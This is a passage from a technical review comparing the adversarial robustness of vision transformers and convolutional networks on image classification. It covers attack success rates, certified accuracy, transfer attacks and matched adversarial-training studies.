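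The second attack, Bandits, estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and uses earlier estimates to save queries. With an L2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries per image, it fooled ResNet-50 on 94 of 100 images and ViT-B/16 on 91. It needed more queries for the transformer, averaging 1,307 per successful attack compared with 743 for ResNet-50. ViT-L/16 was harder to fool, at 81 images and an average of 2,558 queries. The ResNet-50 pretrained on hashtags was also harder to fool than ViT-B/16, at 85 images, so only the number of queries separates the two families. The attack also fooled the smaller MLP-Mixer on just 41 images but the larger one on 87, an odd result that suggests some caution about success rates from 100 images and one set of attack settings.

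### Certified accuracy

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so Shao and colleagues also computed guarantees, using a method called randomized smoothing. The method adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes a vote. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

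R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the outcome. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With the σ of 0.25 that Shao and colleagues used, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the method estimates the vote shares from a sample.

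Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on such noisy images, so a second network first removes noise from each copy. At a radius of 0.1, the smoothed ViT-S/16 was certifiably correct on 59.4% of images and the smoothed ResNet-50 on 45.8%. ConvNeXt-S, the CNN modeled on transformers, reached 51.6%. T2T-ViT-14, a hybrid that merges neighboring patches before the transformer blocks, reached 40.4%, less than the ResNet.

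The certified radius is an L2 norm of the whole perturbation, while ε limits the change to each number, so a radius of 0.1 is not equivalent to an ε of 0.1. If an attack changes each of an image's 150,528 numbers by at most 0.001 (about 0.26/255), the perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. An image certified at radius 0.4 is therefore safe from every attack at 0.26/255. With ViT-S/16, 44.2% of images were certified at that radius, compared with 31.4% with ResNet-50.

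The guarantee applies to the whole system of noise, cleaning network and vote, and the cleaning network accounts for much of the difference between ViT-S/16 and the ResNets. On noisy images with no attack, cleaning the input gave ViT-S/16 an accuracy of 64.8% and the ResNets 47.8%. Without cleaning, all of them scored about 5% or 6%. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train a good cleaning network for the ResNets. The 14-point gap in certified accuracy at radius 0.1 is no larger than the 17-point gap without an attack, and it is weak evidence of how the bare networks respond to adversarial perturbations.

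### Newer models

Larger and more recent transformers are no safer from direct attacks at ordinary budgets. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked DINOv2, a widely used family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The eight released versions, each with a simple classifier on top, classified between 79.8% and 86.3% of ImageNet images correctly. After 30 steps of PGD at 8/255, their accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.9%. The researchers rounded the attacked images to valid picture files and limited the root-mean-square change to about 2.5 gray levels, so this attack would still work after the images were saved, unlike attacks at a quarter of a gray level.

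Pulfer and colleagues also proposed a defense that adds a few secret learned vectors to the transformer's input. The defense raised accuracy under attack to between 30.5% and 69.9%. They call the attacks white-box but computed them on the model without the secret vectors, so the figures do not apply to an attacker who knows the whole system.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) likewise found that DINOv2 copes well with blur, JPEG compression and other common distortions, but that plain PGD severely degrades its performance. By contrast, *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) found that PGD with full access fooled DINOv2-based detectors of AI-generated images at most 62% of the time. The paper credits the stability of DINOv2's internal features. That explanation seems to conflict with the results of Pulfer and colleagues, whose attacks changed those features almost completely. The average cosine similarity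 between features before and after the attack was at most 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A detector with two possible answers is also a very different target from a classifier with 1,000. None of these three results compares DINOv2 with a CNN of similar accuracy, so they show that modern transformers are vulnerable but not whether they are more or less vulnerable than CNNs.

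### Differences other than architecture

The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says that early claims of robustness often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs. In Shao and colleagues' study, the ViTs have 49 to 304 million parameters, while several of the CNNs are much smaller, including ShuffleNet with 2 million and MobileNet with 4 million. Shao and colleagues chose released models because they thought each architecture should have the training that suits it best, and a common recipe could put some models at a disadvantage. Comparing released models is a reasonable way to assess the models people use, but it cannot separate the effect of architecture from those of size, training data and training recipe.

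One pair of models in their results, the transformer DeiT-S/16 and the CNN ResNeXt-50, is closely matched. They have 22 million and 25 million parameters, were trained only on ImageNet, and have almost identical accuracy on unaltered images (77.7% and 77.6%). With a perturbation limit of 0.26/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 30.2% for the transformer and 13.2% for the CNN. Size, training data and accuracy on unaltered images cannot explain that gap, but the training recipe could, because DeiT's uses much heavier data augmentation.

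How much a recipe can do is clear from models that share an architecture. Shao and colleagues tested four versions of the 12-layer Base transformer with 16-pixel patches, and these are their accuracies under AutoAttack at the same budget:

| Training of the Base transformer | Robust accuracy at 0.26/255 |
|---|---|
| DeiT, ImageNet only | 20.4% |
| Original ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 39.8% |
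| DeiT with a CNN as teacher (and one extra input vector) | 42.7% |
| ImageNet only, with sharpness-aware minimization | 59.8% |

Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model toward weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The best and worst versions are 39 points apart, more than the 27 points between the original ViT and ResNeXt-50. The least robust version falls just below the best CNN in the study, which kept 21.6%.

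Results on a newer set of released models suggest that the training method can also determine whether a ViT or a ResNet is more robust. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked models that had learned from ImageNet without labels. Two of the training methods, DINO and MoCo v3, were available for both a ResNet-50 and a ViT of similar size. Under 40-step PGD at a quarter of a gray level, the ViT trained with DINO kept 51.0% and the ResNet 25.9%. With MoCo v3, the ResNet did better, keeping 42.6% to the ViT's 33.5%. At one gray level, none of these four models kept more than 4%.

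## Attacks transferred between convolutional networks and transformers

With access to the target's gradients and a budget of 16/255, PGD fools both ViTs and CNNs on practically every image. A perturbation computed on a CNN, however, usually fails against a ViT. Transformers look more robust in this kind of transfer test than in any other, but the result depends heavily on which CNN the attacker uses and how it was trained.

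### Transfer in the 2021 studies

Benz and colleagues ran seven steps of BIM at 16/255 on each of their models and tried the resulting images on all the others. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models. These rates include errors the models already make without an attack, which the first row shows.

| Perturbation computed on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
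| No attack | 9.3% | 10.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 84.7% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 40.8% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.2% | 14.7% | 100% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 13.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9% | 25.3% | 40.8% | 32.0% |

ResNet-18 misclassified 80.6% of images perturbed to fool ResNet-50, while ViT-B/16 misclassified only 17.7%. More than half of the ViT's errors probably existed before the attack. If the attack corrected none of them, it added about 8 percentage points. Perturbations made to fool ViT-B/16 raised ResNet-50's error rate by about 25 points, to 31.7%. Attacks transferred about as well between the two ViTs as between the two ResNets.

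Mahmood and colleagues paired three ViTs with four CNNs on ImageNet. For each pair, they chose 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, tried FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack at 16/255, and reported whichever transferred best. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the attack worked better from the ViT to the CNN than the other way. For example, perturbations from a ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel inputs fooled a BiT ResNet-50, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on 34.3% of images, while perturbations from the BiT model fooled the ViT on 11.8%. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 23.8% of images, compared with 9.8% for those from the BiT model.

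PGD perturbations limited to one gray level barely transfer between ViTs and ResNets. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues exchanged them within twelve pairs of a ViT and a ResNet, the ResNets lost at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and the ViTs at most 1.3. In one pair, PGD left a ResNet-101 with 8.1% accuracy when it used that network's own gradients, but 79.7% when it used the ViT's. The ResNet lost more than the ViT in all twelve pairs, though often by only a few images out of 1,000. The study did not exchange perturbations between different ResNets, so it does not show how much of the failure to transfer is due to the change of architecture and how much to the small perturbation limit.

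At 16/255, by contrast, the perturbation is strong enough to act partly as ordinary noise, and ViTs often cope better than convolutional networks with degraded images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101 that they had pretrained on ImageNet-21k. After corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather, the ViT classified 65.8% of images correctly and the ResNet 58.1%, although their accuracies on clean images were less than two points apart. Some of the asymmetry between the two directions of transfer may therefore come from ViTs' general tolerance of poor image quality rather than specific resistance to adversarial patterns.

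### The skip gradient method from a ResNet

The original tests of SGM targeted only CNNs. In the later study, Wang and colleagues added transformers. They ran ten-step PGD on ResNet-50 for 5,000 images at 16/255, with and without SGM.

| Target | Kind | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CNN | 45.00% | 58.68% |
| SENet-154 | CNN | 17.76% | 37.86% |
| Inception v4 | CNN | 13.74% | 26.98% |
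| TNT-S | Transformer | 13.26% | 23.88% |
| Visformer-S | Hybrid | 8.76% | 22.09% |
| ConViT-B | Transformer | 2.78% | 7.92% |

TNT-S divides each patch into smaller patches and applies attention at both levels. Visformer-S replaces some transformer components with convolutions, and ConViT-B starts training with attention that favors nearby patches.

SGM nearly tripled the success rate on ConViT-B but still failed on 92% of images. On Visformer-S it raised the rate by 13 points, about as much as on VGG16, but from a much lower starting rate. SGM therefore also improves attacks on transformers, but they remain harder to attack than an easy target such as VGG16. An attacker might do somewhat better by tuning the decay factor γ, which was 0.6 here.

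The results do not separate all the CNNs from the transformers. Inception v4 is a CNN, but it was fooled at rates close to those of the transformer TNT-S. Wang and colleagues had to enlarge the attacked images for Inception v4, which may have weakened the perturbations. However, SENet-154, another CNN, received the images at their original size and was also far harder to fool than VGG16.

Changing the attack that SGM modifies made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues combined SGM with many other methods, including SIA, which randomly transforms blocks of the image before each gradient computation, and RFA, which alters the surrogate's weights rather than the attack procedure. SIA and RFA had similar success rates against VGG16 (90.88% and 87.71%), but against ConViT-B, SIA reached 6.63% and RFA 36.82%. Adding SGM raised the ConViT-B rates to 12.40% and 51.37%. With RFA and SGM together,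 attacks computed on ResNet-50 also succeeded on 76.16% of images against TNT-S and 73.28% against Visformer-S.

An attack can therefore work on nearly every image against one CNN but fail against a transformer. Researchers who test a new transfer method only on CNNs learn little about how well it will work on transformers. The RFA results also show that a CNN can be a good surrogate for a transformer if the attacker changes the CNN's weights.

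### Stronger attacks from ordinary CNNs

Later methods transfer well even when the attack is computed on a CNN with its usual weights. The 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares more than a hundred transfer attacks at 16/255, most of them computed on ResNet-50. Its success rates include images that the target model already misclassified before the attack. In this table, SGM builds on the momentum attack rather than plain PGD.

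| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum with SGM | 73.2% | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

FGSM transferred better than BIM to all three targets because BIM overfitted to the surrogate, as earlier work had found among CNNs. SGM raised the momentum attack's success rate by 4 points on the ViT and 14 on Swin. OPS, one of the newest methods in the comparison, computes gradients under many random image transformations and small random perturbations. It fooled the ViT on 90.6% of images without using a transformer.

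Attacks also transfer better when the attacker computes them on several CNNs at once. With four CNNs, the momentum attack fooled the ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%, more than double the rates from ResNet-50 alone. A perturbation that has to fool four networks presumably relies less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, report a similar pattern. The momentum attack, run on ResNet-50, fooled DenseNet-121, another CNN, on 84.4% of images, a ViT on 21.1% and ConViT on 13.7%. At each step, their own method averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, each randomly distorted as if the camera had moved. This raised the success rates to 60.0% on the ViT and 54.3% on ConViT, and combining it with OPS raised them to 82.3% and 83.6%.

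Ten steps with 20 copies take 200 gradients per image, compared with 10 for the plain momentum attack, and Liang and colleagues note that methods such as OPS generally need considerably more computation than those that use a single kind of transformation. An attacker with a few valuable images can easily do this much computation. Most of the early comparisons used plain attacks, so they clearly understate how vulnerable transformers are to perturbations from CNNs.

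Absolute success rates also vary between studies. The momentum attack, made on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255, fooled a ViT on 14.5% of images in the 2026 benchmark and 21.1% in the experiments of Liang and colleagues. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, report 34.9% for nominally the same attack. Software may explain part of the difference. Jiang and Chen ran the momentum attack from ResNet-50 to Swin-B with two attack libraries and measured 40.9% with one and 23.9% with the other. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

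### Adversarially trained surrogates

A simpler way to fool a transformer with images made on a CNN is to use an adversarially trained CNN, which has learned to resist attacks. Jiang and Chen replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one and used the same momentum attack and 1,000 images. The success rate rose from 34.9% to 82.3% on ViT-B/16. It also rose on the other three targets, including from 40.9% to 68.6% on Swin-B.

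They then varied the strength of the surrogate's adversarial training. All the surrogates in this experiment were ResNet-50s, and all but the first were trained on PGD examples, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The attack's budget was always 16/255.

| Training budget of the surrogate | Success on ViT-B | Success on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 90.0% | 86.0% |
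| 2/255 | 87.8% | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 62.6% | 44.4% |

Training the surrogate with a budget of only half a gray level raised the success rate on ViT-B from 34.4% to more than 90%. Stronger training then made the surrogate less useful, though even the most strongly trained one beat the ordinary ResNet-50. The experiment used 500 images, so the small difference between the first two training budgets may be due to chance, but the initial rise and the later decline are far too large for that.

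Jiang and Chen suggest that adversarial training may align a network's gradient with features that other architectures also use, but they did not test this directly. They measured how steady the gradient is by changing each pixel value by up to one gray level. The average cosine similarity between the old and new gradients was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. A steadier gradient makes the attack less likely to follow irregularities that exist only in the surrogate.

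Their main finding is that random resizing and padding, which many attacks now use by default to improve transfer, raised the ordinary surrogate's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 34.9% to 49.2% but lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's from 82.3% to 75.5%. Averaging over transformed copies seems to remove noise from an unsteady gradient but only distort a steady one, which has little noise to remove. Leaving this option on when testing a transformer with a robust surrogate will therefore make the transformer look more resistant to transfer attacks than it is.

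Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar benefit from adversarially training more kinds of surrogate. They adversarially trained 36 architectures at 2/255 and used four of the smaller ones, in both ordinary and adversarially trained versions, to attack larger models. Their attack uses momentum and averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. The next table gives the accuracy left on 2,000 images at 16/255, so lower figures mean better transfer. The two targets, both ordinarily trained, are ViT-B/16 and EfficientNetV2-L, a large CNN with nearly the same clean accuracy.

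| Surrogate | ViT-B/16, ordinary surrogate | ViT-B/16, robust surrogate | EfficientNetV2-L, ordinary surrogate | EfficientNetV2-L, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.80% | 83.80% | 84.35% | 84.35% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.05% | 34.60% | 46.85% | 42.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 43.85% | 29.65% | 39.45% | 38.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.35% | 39.95% | 60.35% | 48.90% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 33.90% | 39.45% | 59.40% | 58.15% |

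Adversarial training made all three CNNs better surrogates for ViT-B/16, and attacks crafted on them lowered its accuracy by a further 14 to 20 points. But adversarial training made ViT-Tiny, a smaller model from the same family as ViT-B/16, a worse surrogate. An ordinarily trained surrogate from the same family probably shares many of the target's peculiarities, and adversarial training may remove some of them.

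The effect was larger still when the target was adversarially trained too. An adversarially trained ViT-B/16 classified 68.2% of clean images correctly, and 53% to 57% under attacks from ordinary CNNs. Under attacks from adversarially trained CNNs, it got only 17% to 22% right. Awad and colleagues argue that adversarial training leads different models to rely on the same visible parts of an object, such as the head and legs of an ostrich, and so to share the same weaknesses. They compared maps of which pixels influenced a few predictions, and this evidence is suggestive but far from proof.

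### Whether poor transfer means robustness

The low success rates of CNN attacks on transformers do not show that transformers are robust, because attacks computed on transformers also transfer poorly to CNNs. When Wang and colleagues computed plain PGD on a ViT-B, it fooled seven CNNs on between 5.8% and 16.3% of images. The same attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled their three transformer targets on between 2.8% and 13.3%. CNNs are nevertheless vulnerable, since PGD with access to their gradients fools them almost every time.

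Attacks can also transfer poorly between two CNNs. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Mahmood and colleagues found that perturbations from the BiT ResNet-50 fooled a small ResNet-56 on only 7.0% of images, compared with 10.9% for ViT-B/16. PGD using the ResNet-56's own gradients fooled it on every image, so the low transfer rate shows only that the two CNNs are vulnerable to different perturbations.

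However, a difference between families would lower transfer in both directions, whereas the 2021 studies usually found lower transfer from CNNs to ViTs than from ViTs to CNNs. Either ViTs are harder targets or they are better surrogates. Attacking both kinds of network from a third can help separate these possibilities. Benz and colleagues found that perturbations from Mixer-B/16 raised the error rates of ViT-B/16 and both ResNets by 24.5 to 25 points, and that of ViT-L/16 by about 15 points. The Mixer cuts images into patches as a ViT does, which may make its perturbations more effective on ViTs. Still, the large advantage that ViT-B/16 has against attacks from ResNets disappears when the surrogate is a Mixer.

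The results for EfficientNetV2-L, a CNN, also count against a general advantage for transformers. It was less robust than ViT-B/16 against two of the three ordinary CNN surrogates and equally robust against the third, but it was 8 to 9 points more robust against the adversarially trained CNNs. It has more parameters (119 million compared with 87 million), so the comparison does not isolate architecture, but it does show that a large CNN can match or beat a transformer in this kind of test.

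The experiment with different training budgets is the strongest evidence that much of the apparent robustness comes from the surrogate. With the same ViT, attack and attack budget, changing only how the ResNet-50 surrogate was trained raised the success rate from 34.4% to 91.8%. Perturbations that fool the ViT therefore exist within the attack budget for most images, and an attacker can find them using a CNN's gradients. A low success rate with an ordinary CNN is poor evidence that the target is robust, although it is an obstacle for an attacker who has no better surrogate.

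### Combining a CNN and a transformer as a defense

Mahmood and colleagues tested whether poor transfer could protect a system. They combined a ViT-L/16 with a large BiT ResNet and chose one of the two at random to classify each image. A perturbation computed on the ViT fools it almost every time, but fooled the BiT model on only 26.3% of ImageNet images. Since each model handles half the images, the attack's expected success rate is about 63%. The defense does not reduce accuracy on clean images, because the two models are about equally accurate.

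The combination did help against attackers without access to the models' gradients. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data, labeled it by querying the defense, and trained a surrogate ViT on those labels. The combined system classified 57% of the attacked images correctly, 26 points more than a single model. Against an attack that searches for a perturbation using up to 10,000 queries per image, the gain was 32 points on ImageNet. Some of the ImageNet gain may come from the random choice of model. The same image can get different answers on different queries, which would disrupt the search whichever two models were combined.

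The defense failed against an attacker with full access to both models. The expected success rate of 63% applies to an attacker who computes the perturbation on only one of them. Mahmood and colleagues instead combined the gradients of the two, so that each step raised both losses, and fooled the system on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images. Perturbations that work on both kinds of network are therefore common at this budget, even though attacks computed on one network rarely produce them.

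An attacker without access to the models could try something similar by training a surrogate CNN and a surrogate transformer and combining their gradients. The CIFAR-10 test used only a single ViT as its surrogate, so the 57% may overstate how well the system withstands an attacker who knows or guesses that it contains both kinds of model.

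## Comparisons that match size and training

Several groups have trained transformers and CNNs under similar conditions to isolate the effect of architecture. Most used adversarial training, since ordinarily trained models of either kind fail almost completely at 4/255, the standard ImageNet perturbation budget. The robustness gap between the two families is much smaller in these studies than among released models, and which family is more robust can depend on the training recipe.

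### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low even after an attacker has perturbed every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where |δ| is the largest change to any pixel value. Mądry and colleagues, who put the problem in this form, used PGD to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD with the current weights. It then holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and takes a step that lowers the loss. The next batch needs a new attack, because the weights have changed.

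Holding the perturbed images fixed ignores that new weights would also change the worst perturbation. This hardly matters for a small step, because at a maximum, shifting the perturbation slightly within the budget cannot raise the loss to first order.

Adversarial training with a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update needs K gradients for the attack and one for the weights. On ImageNet, most researchers therefore train with attacks of only one to three steps and test with much longer ones. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, often by about ten percentage points for a ResNet-50.

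### DeiT-S and ResNet-50

The best-known matched comparison is *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021). They objected that earlier studies had compared transformers of about 86 million parameters with CNNs of about 25 million, and that the models differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation. They compared DeiT-S (22 million parameters) with ResNet-50 (25 million), training both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. The two models reached almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.8% and 76.9%.

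Without adversarial training, the transformer was slightly more robust. AutoAttack at 0.26/255 left DeiT-S with 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 17.8%, but at 4/255 it left both with 0%. When Shao and colleagues attacked the released DeiT-S and ResNeXt-50 with the smaller budget, the gap was 17 points rather than 4. Those two models also had similar sizes and accuracies, so the training recipe probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

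Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a single PGD step per batch, and attacked them at the same budget on all 50,000 validation images. They also trained a ResNet-50 with GELU, the activation function that DeiT uses, in place of ReLU.

| Model | Activation | No attack | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
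| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With ReLU, the CNN is about 8 or 9 points less robust than the transformer, but replacing ReLU with GELU removes the difference. Because this change adds no attention, self-attention cannot explain DeiT-S's lead over the original ResNet-50 at this budget.

### Why a smoother activation might help

ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 as z crosses zero. GELU outputs z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its curve looks like ReLU's with the corner rounded off, and its slope rises only from 0.42 to 0.58 between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1.

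Adversarial training uses gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights, so a corner in the activation function could do harm in both places. A one-step attack takes its direction from the gradient at the starting point. If the step pushes many units across their corners, the gradient at the end point is quite different, and the network trains on weaker adversarial examples than the perturbation budget allows. The gradient for the weights passes through the same units, so two nearly identical images can produce quite different updates.

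Bai and colleagues follow earlier work in blaming ReLU's lack of smoothness, but their experiment shows only that replacing ReLU with GELU helps. The size of the benefit may depend on the weak training attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists another group's ResNet-50, trained with three attack steps and presumably with the usual ReLU. It kept 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, only about two points below the GELU version trained with one step.

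GELU does not seem to make a network much more robust by itself, either. ConvNeXt uses it, but without adversarial training, the ConvNeXt-S that Shao and colleagues tested kept only 15.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.26/255, slightly more than ResNeXt-50.

### Why DeiT-S first failed to train

The first attempt to train DeiT-S adversarially produced a model with about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues traced the failure to DeiT's data augmentation, which randomly distorts images (RandAug), blends pairs of images and their labels (MixUp), and pastes a rectangle from one image into another (CutMix). These techniques keep a transformer from overfitting, but adding adversarial perturbations made the examples too hard for a network at the start of training.

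To fix this, they increased the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example raising the distortion level in RandAug from 1 to 9, and then continued at full strength. The final model kept about 44% under the same attack.

Removing the augmentation and using the ResNet's optimizer also prevented the collapse, but DeiT-S trained this way lost 6.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images and 8.4 points under 100-step PGD. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimizer, AdamW, and became unstable with the heavy augmentation. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight, which transformers need because their attention modules have very uneven gradients.

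The "unified" setup of Bai and colleagues includes more than one training recipe. In the comparison where the two models performed equally well, DeiT-S was trained with AdamW and heavy augmentation, while ResNet-50 was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and no heavy augmentation. The models shared the same approximate size, training images, number of epochs, training attack and activation function.

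Augmentation also explained an apparent advantage of DeiT-S against a different kind of attack, which pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S was 47.7% accurate under this attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAug raised it to 52.4%. CutMix covers part of each training image with a piece of another image, which may prepare the network for this kind of attack.

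### Why RobustART favors transformers

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment, also with aligned training, using 49 architectures trained on ImageNet. They concluded, by contrast, that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs of comparable size. ViT, DeiT and ViTAE (a transformer with some convolutional features) did best when models had to withstand all nine attacks. Swin behaved more like a CNN.

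| Setting | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in the main comparison | Yes, at 4/255 | No |
| L-infinity test budgets | 0.26/255 and 4/255 | 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 |
| Augmentation for transformers | Heavy | Light: cropping, flipping and color changes |
| Optimizer | SGD for ResNet-50, AdamW for DeiT-S | SGD for CNNs, AdamW for transformers |
| Learning rate | Drops in steps for ResNet-50, falls smoothly for DeiT-S | Falls smoothly for all models |
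| Activation in the CNN | ReLU, then GELU | No change to match transformers |
| Images counted | All | Only those the model first got right |

The most important difference is adversarial training. Without it, both studies found transformers ahead at a budget of half a gray level or less. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 tied only after adversarial training, at a budget where the ordinarily trained models had already failed. These measurements are therefore compatible, although the two headline conclusions contradict each other.

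Tang and colleagues' results support their conclusion only within a narrow range of perturbation budgets. The DeiT models withstood PGD better than the ResNeXt models at 0.5/255 but worse at 2/255. Of the images ViT-B/16 had first classified correctly, it withstood all nine attacks on 22.3% at the smallest budgets and 0.06% at the middle budgets.

Counting only the images a model classifies correctly before an attack could favor the less accurate model, because the images it gets right may be the easiest ones. Under the light recipe, ViT-B/16 classified just 66.7% of unaltered images correctly and withstood the attacks on 22.3% of those, or 14.8% of all images. A large WideResNet, a CNN with unusually wide layers, withstood the attacks on 9.6% of the images it classified correctly, and therefore on at most 9.6% of all images. The choice of measure thus does not account for ViT-B/16's lead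 over this CNN.

In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues trained some models adversarially. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.3% to 57.8%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.6% to 60.1%, and they concluded that transformers benefit more from it. This is weaker evidence about architecture than their main comparison, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. When they combined standard adversarial training with the transformer's usual heavy augmentation, training did not converge, much as in the first attempt with DeiT-S.

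Under the light recipe, training ViT-B/16 on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images raised its accuracy on unaltered images to 70.0%. The share of those correct answers that stayed correct under the smallest attacks rose from 22.3% to 51.7%. The same mixture lowered the accuracy of CNNs on unaltered images.

### Whether one recipe can be fair

Shao and colleagues object that a shared training recipe can put some architectures at a disadvantage. They are referring to Bai and colleagues, but the objection applies more to Tang and colleagues, who gave every network the same light augmentation. With the augmentation that designers recommend for transformers, ViT-B/16's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 66.7% to 75.1%, and its score for resisting ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise rose from 30.0 to 41.5. ResNet-50's corruption score was 41.4 with the light augmentation. The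 finding that CNNs cope better with such corruptions may therefore come largely from training transformers without the augmentation they rely on.

The light augmentation recipe did less harm to ViT-B/16's adversarial robustness. Of the images the model classified correctly, 22.3% stayed correct under all nine attacks at the smallest budgets with light augmentation, compared with 18.7% with the recommended recipe. As a share of all images, the results are almost equal, at 14.8% and 14.0%.

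The objection is a good reason to let the optimizer and augmentation differ between families, as Bai and colleagues did in their final comparison. It is a weaker reason to test released models, because designers tune those for accuracy on unaltered images, and the training that is best for accuracy may not be best for robustness. Robustness varied widely among the released versions of the Base transformer. A fairer comparison would give each family the same data and similar computing power, and tune each one's training for robustness.

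Shao and colleagues also ran a small adversarial training experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The result was closer to a tie than to their general conclusion. They trained each model for 20 epochs with seven-step PGD, using patches of 4 by 4 pixels for the ViT-B. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 47.6% for the ViT, 48.4% for a WideResNet and 44.4% for a small ResNet-18. With TRADES, a training method that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, the ViT reached 49.2% and the WideResNet 49.3%.

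The ViT had higher accuracy on unaltered images in both cases, but this may be due to its ImageNet pretraining rather than its architecture. Shao and colleagues suspect that the ViT would need more data or longer training to become the more robust model. They trained for only 20 epochs, so their experiment cannot rule that out.

### Better recipes and a modern CNN

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so it poorly represents what convolutional networks can do. Singh and colleagues compared ViTs with the newer ConvNeXt. They trained all models adversarially at 4/255, mostly with two attack steps, and measured robustness with AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images.

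They also tried replacing the first layers with what they call a convolutional stem. In a ViT, the stem replaces the single patch-embedding step with four small convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually. ConvNeXt starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so its stem needs only two such layers.

The next table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 as the training recipe improved. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. "Pretraining" means starting from a model already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way.

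| Training | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S with stem | ConvNeXt-T with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Pretraining | 39.1% | 41.6% | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 49.5% |

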